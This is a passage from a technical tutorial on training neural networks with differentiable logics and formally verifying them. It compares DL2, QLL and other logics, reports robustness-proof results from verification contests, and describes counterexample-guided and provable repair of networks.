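Training with DL2 more than tripled the share of sixes that satisfy the rule, but the network did not learn to recognise any of them as sixes. It only stopped classifying upside-down sixes as nines. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues conclude from the slopes of DL2's implication that it can never reduce confidence in a premise. They have the direction wrong, because gradient descent moves against the slope, and the table shows that this confidence does fall.

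The method of Li and colleagues changes how the two parts of the rule share the gradient:

1. Rewrite the rule as "the turned image is not a 9, or the image is a 6", and compute the violation of each part, S₁ and S₂.
2. Replace DL2's product with the weighted average τ·S₁ + (1 − τ)·S₂, starting at τ = 0.5.
3. Train τ along with the network, by gradient steps that lower the average. This moves weight to the part with the smaller violation. For parts joined by "and", the steps go the other way, towards the larger violation.
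4. Divide the square of the result by 2δ², where δ² follows the average violation in the batch but never falls below 0.01. The penalty then grows stronger as violations shrink, and nobody has to choose λ.

The update printed in step 4 averages the violations, but the expression it is meant to minimise has its minimum at the average of their squares.

With DL2's product, the push towards "6" is proportional to S₁, so it is weak when the network is unsure about the 9. With the average, the push starts at half strength for every image. But once τ has settled, the loss equals the smaller of the two violations and does not favour the intended part of the formula. The preference for that part probably comes from the data loss, because the labelled nines keep the network recognising nines, which makes the premise harder to falsify.

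If so, the remedy depends on the training conditions, as a newer experiment suggests. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) repeated the task with 10,000 training samples and 5 passes through them, whereas Li and colleagues had used 60. Li's method then recognised none of the sixes and made the premise false for 96.9 per cent of them. Takemura and Inoue's method recognised 92.3 per cent of the sixes, and DeepStochLog, an older system that combines neural networks with probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7 per cent.

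For this rule, their method in effect measures the violation as max(x − y, 0). It pushes the premise down and the conclusion up equally hard until the conclusion is at least as true as the premise. Takemura and Inoue attribute its success to an exact match between network outputs and logical statements. This can't be the whole explanation, because NeurASP, another system with such a match, recognised no sixes. Their set-up also helped, since every unlabelled training image showed the missing digit, which an engineer would not normally know about unlabelled images.

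### The easiest part of an "or"

The Reichenbach loss x·(1 − y) is a product of two violations, like DL2's loss for "or", so the same calculation applies to any disjunction of two parts. If the parts start with violations of 0.1 and 0.8, small gradient steps bring the first to zero while the second is still 0.79. Training therefore satisfies the part that was closer to true at the start, whether or not it is the right one for that input.

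A network can acceptably satisfy property 2 of ACAS Xu by making any one of the four turns score worse than "clear of conflict". The CIFAR-100 rule is a problem because it only requires the total probability of each group of classes to be close to 0 or 1, so a network that is certain of the wrong group also satisfies it. Li and colleagues trained ResNet50, a common image network, with this rule on partly labelled data. DL2 raised the share of images that satisfied the rule from 48.5 to 78.4 per cent, but accuracy fell from 46.6 to 45.3 per cent. With their own method, 87.2 per cent of images satisfied the rule and accuracy was 56.0 per cent.

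When a formula joins conditions with "or", training with Gödel logic tries to reduce only the smallest violation, which can fail in another way. Li and colleagues give the example "v² ≤ −1 or 3v ≥ 2", starting from v = 0. The violations are 1 and 2, so training uses only the first condition, which no real number can satisfy. Its violation has zero slope at v = 0, so v never moves. DL2 multiplies the two violations instead. The product has a slope of −3 at v = 0, and training moves v to 2/3, where the second condition holds.

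Their example against the product is weaker. For "v = 1 or v = 2 or v = 3", they report two additional points with zero slope, at 1.5 and 2.5. These points are actually at about 1.42 and 2.58, and both are local maxima of the loss, so even a tiny disturbance lets gradient descent move away from them and reach one of the three solutions.

An engineer can detect when a network satisfies the wrong part of a disjunction by recording which part holds for each test input and comparing the results with a few dozen hand-labelled cases. The overall satisfaction rate cannot show this because it counts an input as satisfied whichever part holds.

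### Rules that fit several meanings

Sometimes a network can satisfy the rules while attaching the wrong meaning to its outputs, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a small example. A network must learn to read the digits 0 to 3, each of which has its own symbol. The only rules are that the symbols for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that those for 1 and 2 do too. Eight one-to-one assignments of digits to symbols satisfy both rules, and only one is correct. Training can reach a loss of zero with any of the eight.

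An engineer can check for this problem before training, because it depends only on the rules. Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver to list every assignment that the rules permit. If the solver finds more than one, the engineer adds a rule or a label and runs it again. In the example, fixing the symbol for 1 also fixes the symbol for 2, so two assignments remain, not the four that Takemura and colleagues report. Deciding whether the intended assignment is the only one is coNP-complete, so the check can be slow for large sets of rules.

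Training can fail to find the correct assignment of digits to images even when no other assignment satisfies the formula. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on images of the digits 0 to 4 with four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three assignments fit these sums, including one that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct one. With this fifth sum, NeurASP read 97.4 per cent of the digits correctly, Takemura and Inoue's method 68.3 per cent and semantic loss 19.1 per cent. The rules no longer allowed a shortcut, so the remaining errors came from the training. A small set of images with digit labels, used only for testing, would reveal both shortcuts and training failures.

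### Four definitions of robustness

A formula can also differ from what its author meant. "Robust" has at least four formal meanings, which Casadio and colleagues compare. Each applies to every input x within ε of a data point x̂.

| Definition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Standard | The output differs from f(x̂) by at most δ |
| Lipschitz | The output differs from f(x̂) by at most L times the distance from x to x̂ |
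| Classification | The correct class has the highest score |
| Strong classification | The score of the correct class exceeds a threshold η |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL. Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness only if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5. Neither standard nor classification robustness implies the other.

Three classes are enough to show the gaps. Suppose that the first class is correct and the scores are probabilities.

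| Scores at x̂ | Scores at x | What holds | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.48, 0.10 | Correct class above η = 0.4 | The prediction changes to the second class |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.77, 0.11 | Change of at most δ = 0.05 | Both predictions are wrong |
| 0.51, 0.49, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51, 0.00 | Change of at most δ = 0.05 | The prediction changes |

A threshold above 0.5 prevents the first case when the network outputs probabilities, because the other classes then share less than half of the probability. It doesn't prevent it when the network outputs raw scores. With scores of 3, 5 and 1, for example, the first class's score exceeds a threshold of 0.52, but the second class wins. Casadio and colleagues used η = 0.52, but the networks they verified returned raw scores because their verifier could not handle the function that turns scores into probabilities.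 This may be one reason why training with the threshold barely helped. On clothing images, it raised verified classification robustness from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent.

Their results also show that the definitions can give very different results in practice. For a network trained on the Lipschitz property, the verifier proved standard robustness around all 200 clothing images tested, but classification robustness around only 34 per cent. On road signs, the figures were 97 and 4.5 per cent. The standard property allowed each score to change by 10, which is enough to change the predicted class when the top scores are close. The Lipschitz property used in training was stricter, since L = 10 and ε = 0.1 limit the change to 1.

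Casadio and colleagues nevertheless advise against both classification definitions, because the prediction ought to change near a genuine boundary between two classes. They want the specification loss to measure stability and the data loss to handle correctness. Flinkow and colleagues chose standard robustness for their 2024 experiments for the same reason. This division is sensible during training, but a user who needs correct answers must know whether the network is both stable and correct on the same images, which two separate averages don't show.

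If no class score changes by more than δ, the lead of one class over another shrinks by at most 2δ. An image therefore counts as safe if the correct class leads every other class by more than 2δ and the verifier proves standard robustness around the image.

### Data that the specification does not mention

Some damage appears only when a network is tested on data from another source. Li and colleagues also tested their digit networks on USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits.

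| Training | Accuracy on MNIST (%) | Accuracy on USPS (%) | Rule holds on USPS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss only | 89.4 | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| With semantic loss | 85.5 | 48.7 | 98.8 |
| With DL2 | 89.3 | 69.9 | 98.8 |
| With Li and colleagues' method | 98.8 | 80.2 | 98.8 |

On the original data, DL2 seemed to lower accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, but on USPS it lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, and semantic loss lowered it by nearly 27. All three methods satisfied the rule equally often, so the satisfaction rate did not show the difference. The test data should also include outputs that have no labels in training, such as the colours in He and colleagues' experiment, where a whole category can vanish without affecting the data loss.

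## Checking whether the specification holds after training

A low specification loss at the end of training means only that the last searches found small violations or none. An engineer has to check separately whether the network satisfies the specification, using test points that training did not use. In their 2026 study of QLL, Flinkow and colleagues define three measures for this check, based on random samples, an attack and a proof.

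### Random samples, attacks and proofs

All three measures use a region around each test point. Constraint accuracy is the share of random inputs in the region that satisfy the rule, averaged over all test points. Constraint security is the share of test points for which an attack such as PGD finds no violation in the region. Verified satisfaction is the share for which a verifier proves that the rule holds throughout the region.

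A small example shows how far the measures can differ. Let f(x) = 1.05x, with the rule f(x) ≤ 1 and the test points 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The region around each point extends 0.1 to either side but stays between 0 and 1. The rule fails only for x above 0.952, which is about 24 per cent of the region around 0.9.

| Measure | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Constraint accuracy | 92 |
| Constraint security, search on the DL2 loss | 100 |
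| Constraint security, search on the signed violation | 67 |
| Verified satisfaction | 67 |

Both searches start at the test point, x = 0.9, where the output is 0.945. The DL2 loss and its slope are therefore both zero, so the search using that loss never moves. The signed violation has a nonzero slope there, and following it leads to x = 1, where the rule fails.

If the verifier proves the rule around a test point, no attack can succeed there, because the proof covers every input the attack could try. A failed attack proves much less, since it may have missed a violation. On the same test points, therefore,

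verified satisfaction ≤ true share of points where the rule holds ≤ constraint security

Constraint accuracy can't fall below the true share either. But it can be higher or lower than constraint security, because a poor attack sometimes finds fewer violations than random sampling.

These inequalities assume that the verifier is correct and examines the same network, formula and region as the attack. For example, the specification for handwritten digits in Vehicle's *Proving Neural Network Robustness* covers only altered images whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. An attack without this limit may report a violation at an input that the proof does not cover.

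The difference between a failed attack and a proof also matters for testing verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest benchmark with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with PGD. A tool that treats a failed search as a proof will give wrong answers on that benchmark.

### Reporting unknown results

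Verified satisfaction counts a timeout as a failure. This is right for a guarantee, but it groups points that violate the specification with points the verifier could not decide. A report should therefore give the proved, violated and unknown shares separately, along with the verifier, time limit, hardware and number of test points. The true share of points that satisfy the specification lies between the proved share and the sum of the proved and unknown shares.

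Ladner and colleagues report results for two CIFAR-10 networks from the 2026 contest on 10,000 test images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | Proved (%) | Unknown (%) | Possible true share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04 to 72.62 |
| Seven layers, wider | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28 to 74.61 |

The narrower network has the better guarantee, but the wider one may satisfy the rule around more images. Excluding timeouts from the calculation would raise the wider network's figure from 60.3 to 70.4 per cent without any additional proofs.

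A verifier that runs out of time can also return more than "unknown". *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that computes a lower and an upper limit on the smallest margin by which the rule holds and keeps tightening them, so a user who stops it early still knows the range in which the margin lies. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its upper limits were markedly tighter than those from PGD, which means that PGD had not found the worst input.

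### How the QLL study tested its networks

The QLL study applied all three measures to the same networks, so it is the most direct evidence on how training with a differentiable logic relates to proof. Flinkow and colleagues used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing and shoes) and their own 340 photographs of dice, 68 of them for testing. Their four main rules were the threshold rule and the highest-score rule for the correct label, the rule that separates clothing from footwear, and a rule that the network must report exactly one face from each opposite pair on a die as visible.

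Pixels could change by 0.1 or 0.2 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, depending on the rule and data set, and by 4/255 on the dice images. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels followed by two ordinary layers. The researchers trained each combination for 100 epochs and planned five runs with different random seeds.

The verifier was Marabou, run through Vehicle with a limit of 30 seconds per check. For the highest-score rule on digits, Vehicle splits the check of one image into nine queries, one for each wrong digit, and the image passes only if none of the nine has a solution. The specification can also be written to give a separate result for each image. With a single result for the whole data set, one failing image would make that result false.

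Verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training. Attacks ran on the whole test set, but for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the verifier checked only a fixed random subset. The published percentages are consistent with a subset of 100 images.

### Results on handwritten digits

The table shows the verifier's results alongside those of the two attacks, one that uses the network's own training loss and one that uses QLL. All figures are averages over the runs.

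| Rule on MNIST | Training | Resists attack with own loss (%) | Resists QLL attack (%) | Proved (%) | Unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | Data loss only | – | 19.3 | 2.0 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| | STL or QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | Data loss only | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Gödel | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | DL2 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
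| | STL | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

For the threshold rule, the DL2 attack found no violation around any test image for the networks trained with DL2. The verifier proved that the rule held around 24.2 per cent of the images it checked and was inconclusive for 29.2 per cent, so it found counterexamples around the remaining 46.6 per cent. An engineer who relied on the attack alone would have missed violations around almost half of these images.

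Gödel logic did even worse on the highest-score rule. The attack with its own loss failed on 94.7 per cent of the images, but the verifier found counterexamples around 99.6 per cent of them. The other three fuzzy logics gave nearly the same result. Attacks with their own losses failed on between 92 and 95 per cent of the images, the QLL attack failed on at most 0.3 per cent, and the verifier proved the rule for none.

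Only QLL achieved a substantial share of proofs for this rule, and it lowered prediction accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. But its results varied greatly between runs, with a mean of 46.0 per cent and a standard deviation of 23.2 points. DL2's mean of 10.4 per cent is even less informative. Its standard deviation of 21.6 points over five runs is possible only if one network had about 49 per cent and the other four had almost none. A single training run would therefore be little evidence about either logic.

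### Why an attack with the training loss is weak

The DL2 and fuzzy-logic losses, unlike the QLL loss, have zero gradient where the formula holds. An attack starts near a test image, where a trained network usually satisfies the rule, so with these losses it usually has no gradient to follow. Random starting points help only if one of them already violates the rule. For the DL2 networks with the threshold rule, constraint accuracy was 100.0 per cent, so random inputs almost never broke the rule and restarting the search helped little.

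Testing can miss violations of the specification, and training makes this problem worse because it removes the violations that its own search finds. A test that uses the same search then looks mainly in places that training has already corrected, and tends to miss the violations that remain.

The QLL attack uses the same loss that the QLL networks were trained with, so the study has no independent attack on those networks. A better independent test is to search separately for each way of breaking the rule. For the highest-score rule on digits, this means nine searches, one for each wrong label, looking for an input that scores that label above the correct one. This test doesn't depend on how any logic combines the nine comparisons.

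### Results on clothing and dice

The next table compares the logics on Fashion-MNIST and the dice. The settings that control the softness of "and" and "or" (p for QLL and ν for STL) are 5 in every row. The dice also have a "not both" rule, which only forbids reporting two opposite faces together.

| Rule | Training | Resists attack with own loss (%) | Resists QLL attack (%) | Proved (%) | Unknown (%) |
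|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and footwear | Data loss only | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 35.0 |
| | QLL | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 12.0 |
| Dice, exactly one | Data loss only | – | 25.6 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| | DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| | STL | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| | QLL | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 5.9 |
| Dice, not both | Data loss only | – | 56.5 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
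| | Łukasiewicz | 97.4 | 55.3 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| | DL2 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 13.5 | 4.4 |
| | STL | 97.1 | 97.4 | 73.5 | 0.9 |
| | QLL | 95.6 | 95.3 | 69.7 | 2.4 |

QLL's advantage is clearest for clothing and footwear. Lowering its setting from 5 to 1 raised its proved share to 97.4 per cent, while STL's did not exceed 28.4 per cent at any setting. QLL reduced prediction accuracy by about two percentage points at setting 5 and three at setting 1.

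QLL also did better on the two robustness rules for Fashion-MNIST. The verifier proved the highest-score rule for 23.2 per cent of images with QLL and for none with DL2 or STL. It proved the threshold rule, for which STL and QLL have the same loss, for 99.0 per cent of images with either of them and 15.2 per cent with DL2. The DL2 networks had again resisted every attack that used the DL2 loss.

The dice results are less clear. The verifier proved the "exactly one" rule for fewer images in networks trained with DL2 than in networks trained without any rule. But the difference is only about two images out of 68 per network, and the QLL attack found fewer violations in the DL2 networks. This is weak evidence that DL2 did harm, though there is no sign that it helped verification. QLL's lead over STL on the same rule is also smaller than the variation between runs.

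For "not both", STL did about as well as QLL. Their best settings gave 82.4 and 82.9 per cent, and STL was slightly ahead at setting 5. Flinkow and colleagues state in their introduction that QLL has substantially higher proof rates than every competing logic on every constraint, but their tables contradict this for "not both" and for the threshold rule.

An attack that uses the training loss can be misleading, as the Łukasiewicz row shows. For both Łukasiewicz and Gödel logic, prediction accuracy, the proved and unknown shares and their variation between runs all match the baseline exactly, which strongly suggests that the specification loss never changed these networks. In Gödel logic, "not A" is completely false as soon as A is slightly true and stays so however A changes, so the formula has no slope. In Łukasiewicz logic, the loss is already zero when the truth values of the two faces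 add up to 1 or less. Yet constraint security, measured with the networks' own losses, was 95.0 per cent for Gödel and 97.4 per cent for Łukasiewicz. The Łukasiewicz figure was even higher than the network's constraint accuracy of 96.8 per cent, so random sampling found violations around some images where the attack had found none.

The QLL attack can also overestimate how often the specification holds. For "exactly one", it found no violation for 49.7 per cent of the images on the QLL networks, but the proved and unknown shares add up to only 20.6 per cent. Either the search missed violations around at least 29 per cent of the images, or its test for a violation was too lenient. The test can be too lenient because QLL's soft "or" can evaluate a false disjunction as true.

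Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative, with models, data sets and constraints too small and simple to represent real applications. The study therefore does not show whether QLL's advantage would persist in larger networks. They also have no proven bound linking the loss on test data to satisfaction of the original rule, so a low QLL loss can't replace verification.

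### How the size of the region affects the result

A rule that holds throughout a large region also holds throughout any smaller region inside it, so the true share of points that satisfy the rule cannot rise as the radius grows. For the clothing-image classifier in Vehicle's tutorial, the proved share of the 500 images fell from 82.6 per cent at the smallest radius to 29.8, 3.8 and finally 0 per cent. These figures alone don't show whether the verifier found counterexamples or ran out of time for the remaining images.

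The QLL study separates these two causes. It verified each network at the radius used in training and at half that radius.

| Rule and training | Radius | Proved (%) | Unknown (%) | Violated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, threshold, DL2 | 0.05 | 95.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| | 0.1 | 24.2 | 29.2 | 46.6 |
| MNIST, highest score, QLL | 0.1 | 88.2 | 0.8 | 11.0 |
| | 0.2 | 46.0 | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| Clothing and footwear, QLL | 0.05 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
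| | 0.1 | 87.2 | 12.0 | 0.8 |

For DL2 and the threshold rule, most of the decline in the proved share comes from real violations, so a faster verifier would not restore it. For QLL and the highest-score rule, the proved share falls by 42 percentage points, 29 of them because of timeouts. More time or a stronger verifier might turn some of those timeouts into proofs.

The DL2 networks look excellent at a radius of 0.05 and poor at 0.1, so a result at a single radius can mislead. Reporting the largest radius at which the verifier can prove the rule around each test image is more informative. A program can find this radius by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval between a radius that passes and one that fails. The program should record timeouts separately from counterexamples, because only a counterexample shows that the rule fails at that radius.

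### Which networks verifiers can handle

Verification tools have improved considerably since Reluplex. In the 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu checks within about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. Some of these checks originally took days or never finished.

Image networks with a few million weights are harder to verify. On 200 checks with CIFAR-100 networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that the specification held in 127, found counterexamples in 33, and left 40 unsolved. The tool's developers had proposed this benchmark and removed the images that a basic method could verify, so the unsolved share would be lower for randomly chosen images.

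The contest also included 60 checks on networks from certified training, many chosen for their difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved 38, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that combines PGD with bounds but doesn't split cases, also found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing. On CIFAR-100, it matched the winner's 33 counterexamples but again proved nothing. On ACAS Xu, it found only 38 of the 47 counterexamples. A well-built attack may therefore find most violations in small regions around images, but it is less reliable on the large boxes of a global specification.

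The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the contest has 138 million weights, but some of its specifications let only a single pixel change. Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million weights but only five inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools solved 20 of this benchmark's 21 checks. Anyone who claims that a verifier can handle a network of a given size should therefore also state how many inputs can vary, and by how much.

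Guarantees for language models are weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, keeps its choice of next token when its internal input values change slightly. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 2, it certified 40 per cent of 50 samples at a change of 0.002, and the paper found no wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54 per cent, but some certificates were wrong. No theorem shows that a factor of 2 is always enough, so these certificates are not proofs like those for the smaller networks.

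### What a high proof rate leaves open

The verifier's proofs cover only the regions it checked, so a high pass rate on test images is only statistical evidence about new images. Suppose the verifier proves the rule around 99 of 100 randomly chosen images. If new images come from the same source, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that would also pass runs from 94.6 to almost 100 per cent. The interval doesn't show which images would fail, so each new image still needs its own check. If the camera, the lighting or the kinds of object change, the estimate no longer applies.

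The proof may also concern a slightly different function from the one the product runs, because computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the numbers it can represent near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard file format for networks does not fix the order of such operations, and that parallel hardware and automatic optimisation can change it. The same network file can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different machines.

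Rounding matters most when the rule holds by a tiny margin. An engineer can ask the verifier to prove a stricter rule, such as f(x) ≤ 0.999 instead of f(x) ≤ 1. This protects the original rule as long as the total rounding error stays below 0.001, and that bound needs its own justification. A few tools include rounding in the proof. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest, state that its results account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. If the product uses a version of the network compressed to 8-bit integers, the engineer should verify that version, because compression changes the weights and therefore the function the network computes.

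The organisers changed the contest's rules because of rounding. In earlier editions, they accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software. If this output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof.

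Verifiers can contain mistakes too. On the main benchmarks of the 2026 contest, the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which an AI coding agent wrote over two months, came second and had none. To guard against mistakes, a verifier can produce a certificate, which is a record of its proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Marabou can do this for several kinds of network.

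The verified network is usually one part of a larger program. If the program resizes or rescales an image before passing it to the network, a region of network inputs may not correspond to the changes that matter in the original image. The specification can also cover inputs that the program never produces. For example, if "no" is encoded as 0 and "yes" as 1, but the specification allows every value in between, the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97. An engineer should translate each counterexample back into the original quantities before treating it as a fault in the network.

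## What to do when the check fails

A verifier fails to prove a specification when the network violates it or when time runs out. Sometimes the network violates the specification because no accurate network could meet it, or because the labels contradict it. Retraining solves only some of these problems, so the engineer should find the cause before retraining.

### Finding the cause

If the verifier returns a counterexample, the engineer should run the deployed network on it to confirm the violation. If the surrounding program could never produce that input, condition P is too wide and needs narrowing. Otherwise, the network needs correcting.

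If the verifier times out, it returns no counterexample, but a strong attack may still find one. If the attack finds none, the specification may well hold, and a longer time limit or splitting the input region may let the verifier prove it. Retraining with a bound-based loss also makes a network easier to verify, but usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

When no accurate network can meet the specification, training on the specification alone removes the violation, but adding the data loss brings it back, even in a larger network. If a rule fixes the label within a given radius of each data point, the regions around points with different labels must not overlap, so the radius must be less than half the distance between the closest two points with different labels. The engineer can reduce the radius or weaken the output condition Q.

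Labels that contradict the specification are the easiest cause to detect, because you can count the data points that satisfy P but whose labels violate Q. Better training can't resolve the contradiction, so someone who knows the application has to decide whether the label or the rule is wrong, and correct it.

### Retraining on the verifier's counterexamples

Loss-based training already learns from counterexamples, but only from those that its own search finds. Counterexample-guided repair takes them from a verifier instead. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse this loop:

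1. Run the verifier. Stop if it proves the specification.
2. Otherwise, add its counterexample to a list.
3. Find weights with the lowest data loss for which the rule holds at every input on the list, and return to step 1.

Old counterexamples stay on the list so that a later correction can't undo an earlier one. If the loop ends, the network satisfies the specification throughout the region, and its weights are at least a local optimum among all weights that satisfy it.

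The loop may never end, however. In an example from Boetius and colleagues, the network is f(x) = θ − x for x from 0 to 1. Its output must not be negative, and θ should be as close to 0 as possible, so the answer is θ = 1. Suppose θ starts at 0. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, retraining sets θ to 1, and the second round proves that the network meets the specification. But a verifier that stops at any counterexample could return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, staying below 1/2. Retraining raises θ only to the latest counterexample each time, so θ is still 0.49 after 100 rounds.

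Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear models and single ReLUs if the inputs form a box, the specification is linear and the verifier returns the worst counterexample. That counterexample then lies at one of the box's finitely many corners. They also show that the loop can run forever when the inputs are unbounded, but leave open whether it ends for ordinary networks with bounded inputs, the case that covers ACAS Xu and image robustness.

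Stopping at the first counterexample is weaker in theory, but it did little harm in the experiments, which covered 34 repair cases from ACAS Xu and 50 from an MNIST network. Repair usually took fewer rounds with the verifier that looked for the worst counterexample, but each round took so much longer that the verifier that stopped at the first one was faster in most cases. On MNIST, a gradient attack found counterexamples about ten times as fast as a verifier. It therefore makes sense to run the attack until it finds nothing more and only then call the verifier, which often still finds a few violations.

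They also repaired 100 small linear models used for database indexing, with two limits on the prediction error. Since the worst case for such a model is at one of two endpoints, a standard solver can find the best repair without a loop.

| Method | Models that meet the stricter limit (%) | Models that meet the looser limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (loop) | 30 | 77 |
| SpecRepair (loop) | 58 | 94 |
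| Direct solution | 72 | 97 |

The direct solution finds a repair whenever one exists, so the 28 per cent of models it failed to repair could not meet the stricter limit. SpecRepair failed on a further 14 per cent that different weights would have repaired. An engineer whose repair loop fails therefore can't conclude that the specification is impossible to meet.

### Changing one layer, with a proof

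Retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input. Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) instead computes the smallest change to one layer that makes the rule hold on a chosen set of inputs.

Each weight in a ReLU network scales values passing through the network and helps determine which ReLUs are on, meaning that they let their values through. A small change to a weight can switch a ReLU on or off, so the output is not a linear function of the weights, even within one layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps its old weights and determines which ReLUs are on. The second computes the output using those on-off settings, and only its weights change. For a given input, the output is then a linear function of the changes to any one layer.

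In their example, a small network outputs −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The repaired outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 and between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are the changes to three weights in the first layer, the new outputs are

f(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5·Δ₂

f(1.5) = −1 − 1.5·Δ₂ + 1.5·Δ₃ + Δ₄

The smallest total change that works is Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ ≈ 1.13, which gives −0.8 and −0.2. Finding it is a linear programming problem, which standard solvers handle quickly even with thousands of variables. If no change to the chosen layer is sufficient, the solver can also prove that, which gradient descent can't do.

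The method covers infinitely many inputs by dividing the region into pieces on which the network is linear. A linear output condition that holds at every corner of a piece holds throughout it, so the solver only has to consider the corners. The number of pieces limits the method. For networks the size of ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the pieces only for regions with at most two dimensions.

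"Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks" tests its method on an ACAS Xu network that violates property 8, which covers a five-dimensional region and allows either of two advisories. The test uses ten random two-dimensional slices that contain violations. A linear program can't express a choice between two advisories, so at each corner of the regions where the network is linear, the repair requires whichever of the two the original network scored better. Repairing the last layer took 21.2 seconds. Fine-tuning on points sampled from the same slices was stopped after 78 minutes.

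| Result | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Slices proved | 10 of 10 | none |
| New errors at 5,466 points that were correct before | 0 | 650 |
| Violations left at 5,466 other counterexamples | 290 | 216 |

The repaired network therefore still violates property 8. The proof covers only the ten slices, which have no volume in the five-dimensional region, and the improvement elsewhere was measured but not proved. But the repair did no detectable damage, while fine-tuning broke the rule at about one in eight of the points where it had held.

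Side effects were larger for images. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier on 752 photographs of kinds that such networks often misclassify. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 points for two fine-tuning runs. The repair figure is somewhat favourable because they report the layer whose repair reduced accuracy least. In a test with foggy digits, one fine-tuning run was more accurate than a repair of the last layer on both new foggy digits and clear ones. But only the repair came with a proof that the network classifies the digits correctly at every degree of fog along 100 lines, each between a clear and a foggy image.

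*WARP* (2026) extends the idea to Transformers, the networks behind language models. It corrects predictions on chosen inputs by changing a layer near the output, while requiring that predictions on other chosen inputs stay the same. Its guarantees apply to each repaired sample, and the repair problem can become impossible to solve as the number of samples grows.

Rounding a repaired network's weights can undo the repair. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them, which is a different problem from searching among the weights a computer can store. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model edited the weights of small networks and removed all 16 flaws it had detected, but every edit that used weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit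 arithmetic. Ordinary fine-tuning with the networks' original training schedule took about three seconds and repaired all 18 networks in the study. The engineer should therefore try fine-tuning first if it takes little compute, and verify the network again after rounding.

### Building the rule into the output

For some rules, adding a final layer to the network makes a violation impossible. For the rule f(x) ≤ 1, this layer returns the smaller of 1 and the network's raw output, so it turns f(x) = 2x into min(2x, 1).

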